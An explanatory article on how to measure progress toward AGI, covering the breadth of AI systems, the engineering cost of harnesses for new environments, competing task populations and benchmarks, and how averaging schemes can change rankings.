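# Measuring progress toward AGI: the breadth of AI systems and the engineering cost of connecting them to new digital environments

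## What it means for an AI system to be more general

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is more general than another if it can do more kinds of things. A chess engine can beat any human at chess but can do nothing else. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write code, translate letters, play simple games and fill in web forms, though not all equally well. Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system with roughly the range and competence of a person, but they have never agreed on a more exact definition. Measuring progress toward AGI means tracking two things that an ordinary test score obscures or omits: how many different tasks and digital environments one system handles well, and how much engineering people must do before it works in each new environment.

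What "general" means became a more urgent question in September 2026, when two technology executives said that AGI had arrived. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose main novelty was operating ordinary software much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was plainer about his own view, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, 2026). Three days after the release Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, posted that "AGI has arrived".

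Neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out a week later. Each could have used a criterion from his own company. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work, and that Nvidia had earlier spoken of top-tier scores on professional examinations. Yet OpenAI left GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work, out of the launch materials, as TechRepublic noted. Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, using the podcaster Lex Fridman's criterion of an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of a billion dollars (Fortune, 2026). The September post did not mention this. Brockman candidly called AGI a "gray,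 fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks collected in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). None of this shows that the two men were wrong, but no result could contradict a spiritual concept, so the declarations give no way to compare Astra with the model before it or the one after.

### One model in three places

One language model might be given three jobs: playing a puzzle game it has not encountered before, buying a kettle from an online shop, and repairing a broken program in a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands).

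The model does the same thing in all three places. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou et al., 2026) defines a model as a learned function $y = LM(c)$ that turns a context $c$, which may include text, images or video, into an output $y$. Such a function cannot press a key, so if it is given the puzzle and outputs the words "move left", the board does not change.

The difference is the environment, a digital setting in which a system observes and acts, with a rule for judging the outcome. The observations an environment produces and the actions it accepts make up its interface.

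| Environment | What comes out | What can go in | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle game | A picture of the board after each move | Arrow keys, a click on a square | The level ends |
| Web shop | A page, as a screenshot or as its underlying text | Clicks, typing, scrolling | The order holds the right kettle and the right address |
| Terminal | The output of the last command | Any command | The program passes its tests |

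Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the same picture mathematically. At each step $t$ the environment $e$ is in some state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may reveal only part of that state (the shop's stock records stay hidden), and picks an action $a_t$. The next state depends on $s_t$, $a_t$ and $e$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns the history of observations and actions so far, together with the task $g$, into the next action. One environment can host many tasks: buying the cheapest kettle and returning last week's order are two values of $g$ in one shop. The aim is then a single policy that does well on average over environments and tasks,

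$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for task $g$ and $T$ the number of steps. The average runs over some collection of environments, and nothing in the formula fixes which ones belong in it. Zhu also assumes, for simplicity, that the agent has the same kinds of observation and action available throughout. The game, the shop and the terminal break that assumption, and somebody has to write the software that bridges the difference.

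That software is part of the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory, context handling and control logic around a model. Many writers call the harness scaffolding. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation agent = model + harness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives nearly the same one.

The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, first sets up the standing instructions and the list of tools. It then assembles the context, calls the model and checks the type of reply. If the reply is a request to use a tool, say to fetch the kettle's page, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context, compresses the context if it has grown too long, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. A system without this loop answers once and stops, and *What makes a harness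 a harness* (2026) classifies it as a generator rather than an agent.

A harness can do much more than connect a model to an environment. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines it by its purpose, which is to give the model everything useful for the task at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. Taken literally, this definition allows a harness to give the model a lot of help. In the puzzle game, a harness might pass on the raw picture, or it might pass on a list of objects with their coordinates and a note that red squares are doors. In the second case, the programmer, not the model, has identified the objects and discovered one of the rules. A harness with instructions, tools or control logic for one environment, or one family of them, is a custom harness. An environment-agnostic agent keeps the same code, prompts and tools in the game, the shop and the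 terminal.

The definition of "harness" is still unsettled. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the concept as "still consolidating", and Seong and colleagues define the harness as everything except the model, yet list the choice of model among its components. This matters for measurement because a score reflects the whole agent, including both model and harness. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, depending on the harness. OpenAI reported that on the web benchmark Mind2Web its users' tasks now finish 1.9 times as fast as with the previous model, but it updated the harness at the same time, so the figure does not isolate the new model's contribution.

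### Capability, breadth and transfer

Capability is how hard a task a system can do. Breadth is the range of tasks and environments in which it reaches a stated level. A system can easily rate high on one and low on the other. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives the examples of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind's framework of AGI levels keeps capability and breadth on separate axes for the same reason.

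Suppose an agent completes half the game's levels, half the shop's orders and half the terminal's repairs. An upgrade then raises only the terminal figure, to 95%. The average rises from 50% to 65%, although the agent has improved in just one environment. Whether its breadth has grown depends on the success rate chosen in advance as the threshold for covering an environment. The agent covers all three environments before and after the upgrade if the threshold is 50%, but goes from covering none to covering one if it is 60%.

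Transfer means that experience in some environments improves an agent's performance in another. An agent can have breadth without transfer. For example, a system could consist of three specialist programs, one each for a game, an online shop and a terminal, and a switch that selects the right one. It would cover all three environments, but practice at the terminal would not improve its shopping. Its scores could match those of a system that had learned something common to all three. Testing both systems in a fourth environment would distinguish them, because the first has no program for it.

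Some researchers hold that language models achieved AGI years ago. Musser recalls a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI had arrived because models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that a model gains broader abilities by learning to do it. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing to reach the same abilities. Bach objects more to how inefficiently the models learn than to the range of what they can do, and François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, bases his whole account of intelligence on learning efficiency.

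### What counts as one system

Whether one system can do many things depends on what counts as one system. Within days of the two AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and check it. AGI Society sensibly concluded that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do together. Models don't count as one system just because the same company made them, and researchers have tried three stricter criteria.

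The loosest of them keeps the same learning algorithm but retrains it for every task. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) applied one program, the deep Q-network or DQN, to 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. DQN took the screen's pixels as input and learned by trial and error which joystick action was likely to bring the highest future score. With the same network design and settings for every game, it exceeded 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. But the developers trained a new network for each game, so nothing learned in Breakout carried over to Pong. For each game they also supplied an emulator for 50 million frames of practice (about 38 days of play), the score as a reward, the number of available actions and a count of remaining lives. They had chosen the shared settings through informal trials on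 five of the games, so results on those five don't show how well the design works on new games.

DreamerV3 took the same idea much further. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program learns to predict the consequences of its actions and practises inside its own predictions. With one fixed configuration, it learned more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, and collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human demonstrations. This spares experts the work of tuning the algorithm for each new domain. However, each task still needed its own training run, an environment to practise in and a reward, which in Minecraft came from twelve milestones on the way to the diamond. Such practice is hard to arrange on a live website, since few online shops would accept a million trial orders. Zhu notes more generally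 that, outside the standard test beds, there is often no easy way to practise in an environment that can be reset at will.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a single network that also kept the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) across tasks. With 1.2 billion weights, it played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It scored more than half of the expert score on over 450 of 604 tasks. The developers converted pictures, button presses and joint angles into one stream of tokens, the small units in which language models process text. They also supplied demonstrations, most of them from specialist agents that had already learned the control tasks separately, and at test time they could prompt Gato with an example of the task done well. Gato's breadth therefore depended partly on many narrower networks, and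 much of the labour of the DQN approach remained but took place earlier, before Gato was trained.

Today's language-model agents are held to a stricter goal, in which the same deployed agent, with weights and harness unchanged, can start work in a new environment after receiving a description of it. Pan and colleagues tested one model, GPT-5.4 mini, on three benchmarks covering software repair, command-line work and desktop applications. All three used a shared runtime, with a terminal as the model's only built-in tool. The main difference between the setups was a plain-language policy document that set out the stages, checks and stopping conditions of a run. For software repair, the document was 2,900 tokens long, compared with 60,100 for the original code harness, and the agent resolved 73% of issues, compared with 67% for the code version. On desktop tasks the two versions performed about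 the same, at 46.3% and 47.1%. This is much closer than DQN or Gato came to working from only a description. Still, somebody had to write a document for each kind of work, and the system still relied on adapters in ordinary code to run tests, parse results and call the benchmarks' tools.

### The engineers' share

In each of these cases, people supplied something for the new environment that a table of scores does not show. Suppose two agents both succeed on 80% of tasks across ten environments, but engineers spent three weeks per environment writing tools and instructions for the first agent, while the second received only a paragraph for each. In an eleventh environment, the second agent could start the same afternoon, but the first would need another three weeks of engineering before it had a score at all. Part of the first agent's generality came from the engineers' work adapting it to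 each environment.

If $F$ is the human work of building the agent in the first place and $h_i$ the work of making it perform at the stated level in environment $i$, then the total for $n$ environments is

$$H(n) = F + \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

As $n$ grows, the average per environment approaches the average of the $h_i$, however large the initial effort. The integration cost is this recurring part plus any added computing cost. Seong and colleagues argue that it is high because each new domain needs "painstaking, expert-driven harness engineering". They work for a company that intends to sell a remedy and they report no experiments, so their paper is better evidence that the complaint is common than of how high the cost is.

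People also need help in a new environment. A new employee gets an account, a manual and a colleague who can answer questions, and nobody concludes that the employee lacks general intelligence. The help an AI system needs should therefore be compared with what a competent newcomer would receive, rather than with zero. A firm that uses one warehouse program may do very well with a custom harness for it, and need not care how much of the competence comes from the harness. But the integration cost matters to anyone who wants to use a system's results in ten environments to predict how it will perform in an eleventh.

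An AI system may also need human help while it performs a task. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Basil Halperin describes asking GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He said it "got the job done" but needed three hours of supervision. A benchmark that checks only the finished playlists would count this as a success without measuring the human work involved.

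Brockman made a more useful claim about this cost in September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he described the previous two years as a "connector era", in which people had to write specific software to link an AI to each program, and programs without a suitable access point stayed out of reach. He argued that a model that works through the screen is almost a universal connector. He added that some of the written guidance OpenAI's staff had painstakingly prepared for earlier models now made Astra perform worse. If that holds generally, the $h_i$ are falling, and for some environments people may help most by deleting existing guidance. Brockman gave no hours or costs, but these could be measured, unlike the claim that "AGI has arrived". He also acknowledged that companies still need guardrails, oversight and tracking around such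 an agent, and people will have to set those up in each workplace.

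## Choosing which tasks and environments to count

If an agent passes 60 out of 100 tests, we can draw conclusions about its breadth only after specifying what larger collection of tasks those 100 represent, just as a pollster has to specify whether a thousand respondents represent all adults or only likely voters. Statisticians call that larger collection the population. Researchers have proposed four very different populations for AI: every environment a computer could run, the faculties of the human mind, the work people pay for, and whatever interactive environments testers can obtain.

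### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, chose the largest population. After comparing many psychologists' definitions, they settled on intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They took the "wide range" to be all environments that a computer program can describe, and gave an agent $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

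Here $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's average total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 12 bits to describe counts four times as much as one that takes 14.

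Environments can't all be weighted equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They argue that an agent that does not know which environment it is in should treat simpler ones as more likely, and that a test should on average reward agents that do so.

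The formula sharply separates breadth from capability. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays one complex game superbly, but the rest of the sum adds almost nothing to its score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only tabulates which actions have brought rewards, because that program can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. They also point out that Garry Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would need "significant human intervention", which is an integration cost.

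Nobody can compute the score, because being sure of $K(\mu)$ would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can identify all the programs that run forever. More computing improves the estimate but never guarantees that it is right. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and offer a practical approximation. Legg and Hutter had already suggested generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting each result by the program's length.

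The score also depends on the reference machine, the abstract computer for which the programs are written. Changing the machine is like changing the programming language, and an environment with a short description in one language may need a longer one in another. One machine can simulate the other, so no $K$ can grow by more than the length of the simulator. But $K$ is an exponent, so a 20-bit simulator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter concede that a different machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but do not prove it.

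A bigger problem for measuring breadth is that the formula gives very little weight to familiar environments. If a web shop takes a thousand bits more to describe than a toy game, its weight is $2^{1000}$ times smaller, and an agent could fail at all office work with almost no effect on its score. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score well, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the definition. The objection seems right, at least for measurement. Favouring simplicity may help an agent guess which environment it is in, but that doesn't mean people want agents to handle the simple environments.

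### The faculties of the human mind

Nineteen years later, Legg co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework published by Google DeepMind in March that starts from people instead. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI also uses human cognition to determine which abilities to count.

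The protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private, vary in difficulty and format, and undergo an independent audit, as do the results.
2. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

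A system might score above the median person on nine faculties but well below on memory. Burnell and colleagues would expect it to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, even if its average score is high.

This approach is attractive because measuring ten faculties could in principle predict performance in environments that nobody has tested. Poor planning, for example, ought to cause trouble in any long task, whether in a warehouse program or a tax return. However, Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical work, and there is reason to doubt that the relationship will be the same for machines as for people. Legg and Hutter objected in 2007 to giving machines human intelligence tests because a computer might use a separate algorithm for each kind of question and be next to useless at anything else. Private tasks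 and varied formats make it harder to pass a test this way but don't rule it out.

The faculties are also hard to isolate. If a system can search the web, a history question tests its searching rather than its memory. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems because adequate tests for much of the framework did not yet exist. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

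### Work that people pay for

Paid work is more obviously important, and its tasks can be weighted using existing wages and prices. But the two best-known samples of paid work give very different results.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark, covers 44 occupations. They are the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's, with neither labelled, and the result usually reported is the percentage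 of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a benchmark from individual freelance contracts. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and removed those that involved physical labour, took a long time to evaluate or were hard to judge in a web browser, which left 43. They bought samples of past work from freelancers, added a few projects from elsewhere, and after cleaning had 240 projects in 23 categories. One project was a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations. The projects had taken the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. An AI passes a project if human evaluators judge that its work is at least as good as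 the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Import AI (2026) reported a rise to 16.1% by July 2026, and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now lists the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 15.8%. Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes harnesses that allow up to 24 hours per project and use a second agent to criticise the first one's work. The original tests had a one-hour limit, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

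GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks sample paid digital work, and both scores count work at least as good as a professional's. The harnesses and judging procedures differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which typically produces text or an Office file, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video, 3D models and audio, partly because evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Neither score should be read as the share of all digital work that GPT-5.5 can do.

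GDPval's headline score also gives every occupation equal weight, although the benchmark's name suggests weighting by economic value. Each occupation contributes the same number of tasks, regardless of its total wage bill. The public subset on which Patwardhan and colleagues report their results has five tasks per occupation, far too few to establish which of the 44 occupations a model can handle.

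Both benchmarks leave out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues, and both supply everything the agent needs at the start. GDPval also excludes proprietary software. These choices make comparisons fair, but they remove most of what would be unfamiliar to an agent starting work at a new company. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how much engineering it would take to connect the agent to a new company's systems.

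Researchers can also bias the population of tasks by choosing ones that already suit AI. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They found that AI improves continuously across a broad range of tasks rather than in sudden jumps on a few. This is good evidence of broad improvement within their sample. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could address, so their results can't show whether AI is spreading to the rest of the work in O*NET.

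### Suites of interactive environments

GDPval agents receive and return files, whereas agents in an interactive suite have to act inside websites, terminals, games or desktop programs, and someone has to connect them to each one. Of the four populations, interactive suites show both breadth and integration cost most directly.

Benchmark suites differ widely in the tasks they include. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard combines nine benchmarks covering web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*). Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. ARC-AGI-3 contains only unfamiliar games.

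The weakness of these suites is that testers choose tasks and environments partly for convenience. They prefer environments that they can reset after each attempt, score automatically and let an agent damage without consequences. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but that score covers only the tasks that work without internet access, and few office workers could do their jobs for long without it.

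Combining benchmarks can also introduce weights that nobody chose. If four of nine benchmarks involve programming, a simple average gives programming four-ninths of the total. Agents' Last Exam has about two tasks per sub-industry, which is too few to show whether an agent can cope with any particular sub-industry, though it can support a claim about professional work as a whole if the tasks are representative.

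### Between narrow and general

Whichever population researchers choose, they also need a way to describe how much of it a system covers. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined generality as breadth, in a passage that *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes. Their table of AGI levels, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, has six rows for performance, from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (better than all humans), but only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Level 4 requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The table placed Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at level 4 in the narrow column, and the general column at that level was still empty.

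Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to classifying AI systems as either narrow or general. A program that progressed from chess to all board games and then to bookkeeping would have become much more general, but it might be classed as narrow throughout. They propose five levels of generality, based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. Generality is one of four dimensions they use to describe agents, along with autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy (the ability to affect an environment).

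Their objection to the table is fair, but it applies less to Morris and colleagues' definition, which already treats generality as a matter of range. Five levels are better than two for tracking progress, but they don't determine what counts as a separate task. Writing programs in twenty languages could be one task or twenty, depending on the population. Once researchers have specified the population, they can report the percentage of it that a system covers, which can show smaller changes than any set of levels.

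### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose two systems, A and B, attempt the same four environments. All the numbers are invented. The simplicity weights follow Legg and Hutter's rule for programs of 10, 11, 12 and 13 bits, rescaled to total 100%. The wage weights reflect how much employers pay for work in each environment.

| Environment | Simplicity weight | Wage weight | A's success rate | B's success rate |
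|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grid game | 53% | 5% | 90% | 50% |
| Puzzle game | 27% | 5% | 75% | 40% |
| Web shop | 13% | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Accounting program | 7% | 60% | 30% | 75% |

Let a system cover an environment if it succeeds on at least 70% of the tasks there. Its breadth is then

$$B=\sum_i w_i c_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of environment $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the system covers it and 0 otherwise. A covers the two games, and B covers the shop and the accounting program. With simplicity weights, A's breadth is 80% and B's is 20%. With wage weights, A has 10% and B has 90%. If all four environments count equally, the systems tie at 50%.

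More testing in these environments wouldn't settle which system is broader, because the disagreement is about the weights. But if A covered everything that B covers and more, it would be at least as broad as B under any weighting. Researchers who can't agree on a population can still agree on how such pairs of systems compare.

Changing the pass mark can also reverse which system ranks as broader. At a pass mark of 85%, A covers only the grid game and B covers nothing, so A is broader even with wage weights, at 5% to B's 0%.

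### A procedure for choosing

A tester can avoid many of these problems by making four decisions before running any system. First, she states the population and its weights in a sentence. For example, the population might be the computer work of office staff in small British firms, weighted by the hours they spend on it. This definition excludes a lot, but readers can see what it excludes and disagree.

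To draw the sample, she could contact randomly chosen staff at random moments of the working day and record which program they are using and what for. Programs used for more hours will appear more often, so the sample needs no further weighting. If she draws 40 environments this way and an agent passes in 24, its estimated breadth is 60%, give or take about 15 percentage points. That margin of error would not be justified for 40 benchmarks chosen for convenience. Including both short and long tasks does not ensure a good range of difficulty either, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the time a human needed rose.

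She won't be able to test some of the programs she draws, perhaps because they hold medical records. She should publish how many she dropped and why, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their categories. Suppose the excluded programs account for 30% of working hours. The estimate of 60% then applies only to the other 70%, so the agent covers an estimated 42% of all hours if it would fail in every excluded program, and 72% if it would pass in all of them.

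She then has to keep part of the sample hidden. Mazeika and colleagues hold back 230 of their 240 projects, which prevents developers from training on the answers. But to support claims about new environments, she needs to hide whole environments, because a developer who has seen the accounting program can write instructions for it in the harness even without knowing the test questions. She might release ten extra environments for practice and keep the original 40 secret, replacing any that developers learn about.

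Last, she fixes the pass mark, the number of attempts, the time and money allowed for each, and the method of judging. Otherwise she may be tempted to choose whichever measure favours the system she prefers. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on pass rate by 43.4% to 42.6%, a difference of one task, but loses by 71.6% to 73.1% in a second column headed "Score". The choice of judge can matter even more than the pass mark. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. The researchers had calibrated the judge on earlier models, and its overall pass rate for those models had been about right.

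## Combining scores into a measure of breadth

After scoring a system on many tasks, a tester has to combine the scores into a measure of breadth. Most people take an average, but an average doesn't show which tasks the system failed, and other simple statistics can give very different results from the same scores.

The best-known example is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. It leaves out physical abilities and groups the rest into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score.

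They then split each domain into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, is worth ten points, with two each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. GPT-5 earned nine because it got only half marks for culture. People can grade a system by hand from the task descriptions, using whatever good benchmarks exist at the time, so two careful graders may reach different totals. The table shows the published scores as a percentage of the points available in each domain.

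| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Total (average)** | **27%** | **57%** |

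Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and remember them later, such as the name of someone the system met the day before.

Newer models seem to have no official score. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) took its domain scores from the 2025 table. The 57% is the score of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and doesn't measure GPT-6 Astra.

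### Four statistics from one table

GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so no sensible statistic could rank GPT-4 as broader. But the statistics give different estimates of how far each model has progressed, and some show no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. The minimum is the lowest score. The last statistic is the number of domains in which the model reaches a chosen pass mark.

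| Statistic | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |
| Domains at 40% or more | 4 | 8 |
| Domains at 50% or more | 2 | 5 |
| Domains at 80% or more | 1 | 3 |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by the arithmetic mean, at 57%, but its geometric mean is 0% because it scored zero on memory storage. GPT-4's geometric mean is also 0%. If GPT-5 had scored 10% on memory storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen only to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen to 49%.

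The geometric mean is so sensitive near zero that it depends on details missing from the table. Hendrycks and colleagues describe memory storage as "scoring near 0%" in their discussion, but print 0% in the table. A true score of 1% would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 39%. A test with a few dozen questions about the previous day's conversation couldn't reliably distinguish 0% from 1%.

Counting domains above a pass mark comes closest to measuring breadth, but it ignores any change that doesn't cross the mark. With a mark of 50%, GPT-5's new ability to handle images doesn't raise the count, because the visual processing score rose only from 0% to 40%.

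The arithmetic mean equals the count of domains passed, expressed as a share of all domains and averaged over every pass mark. For GPT-5, averaging the share of domains covered at pass marks of 1%, 2%, and so on up to 100% gives exactly 57%, the same as its arithmetic mean. The mean therefore gives every pass mark equal weight, including very low ones that no employer would accept. A tester who cares only about competent work should plot coverage against the pass mark and look at the part of the curve where the pass mark is above, say, 70%.

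### Penalising uneven profiles

In an arithmetic mean, ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten points lost in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence doesn't work like that. Reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on storage, so a severe weakness in one faculty limits what a system can do with the others. Fourati replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of means,

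$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, and $p$ sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At $p=1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at $-1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as $p$ falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Rather than pick one value, Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to 1. This "area under the curve" score is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58% in the version of the table that Fourati used.

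The stricter score makes both models look much further from AGI. It also makes progress look faster in relative terms, since GPT-5's score is more than three times GPT-4's instead of about twice.

A single zero score makes every mean with $p\le 0$ zero, so Fourati replaced each zero with one millionth, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper therefore gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true figure is 0%. The choice of one millionth is arbitrary. With the published scores, a floor of one thousandth would give 31%, and a floor of one billionth would give 8%. The area score changes less with the floor. It is about 28% with one thousandth and 23% with one millionth.

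Strict means have a deeper problem, which is that they depend on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning despite scoring zero for adaptation, a skill worth one point in a hundred. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within the domain, the score fell to 19%. Any broad ability contains some narrow skill that a system lacks, so a tester who keeps subdividing will eventually push every system's score towards zero, and probably most people's too.

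Fourati supports the area score by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored roughly 10% and 18%. GPT-5's area score of 24% is closer to these results than 58% is. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human cognition have no common scale, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely the scores matched.

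Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. A system with no memory storage and perfect scores in the other nine domains would get about 38% on Fourati's area score. Fourati acknowledges that the strictest means are too punitive and that no single number can capture general intelligence.

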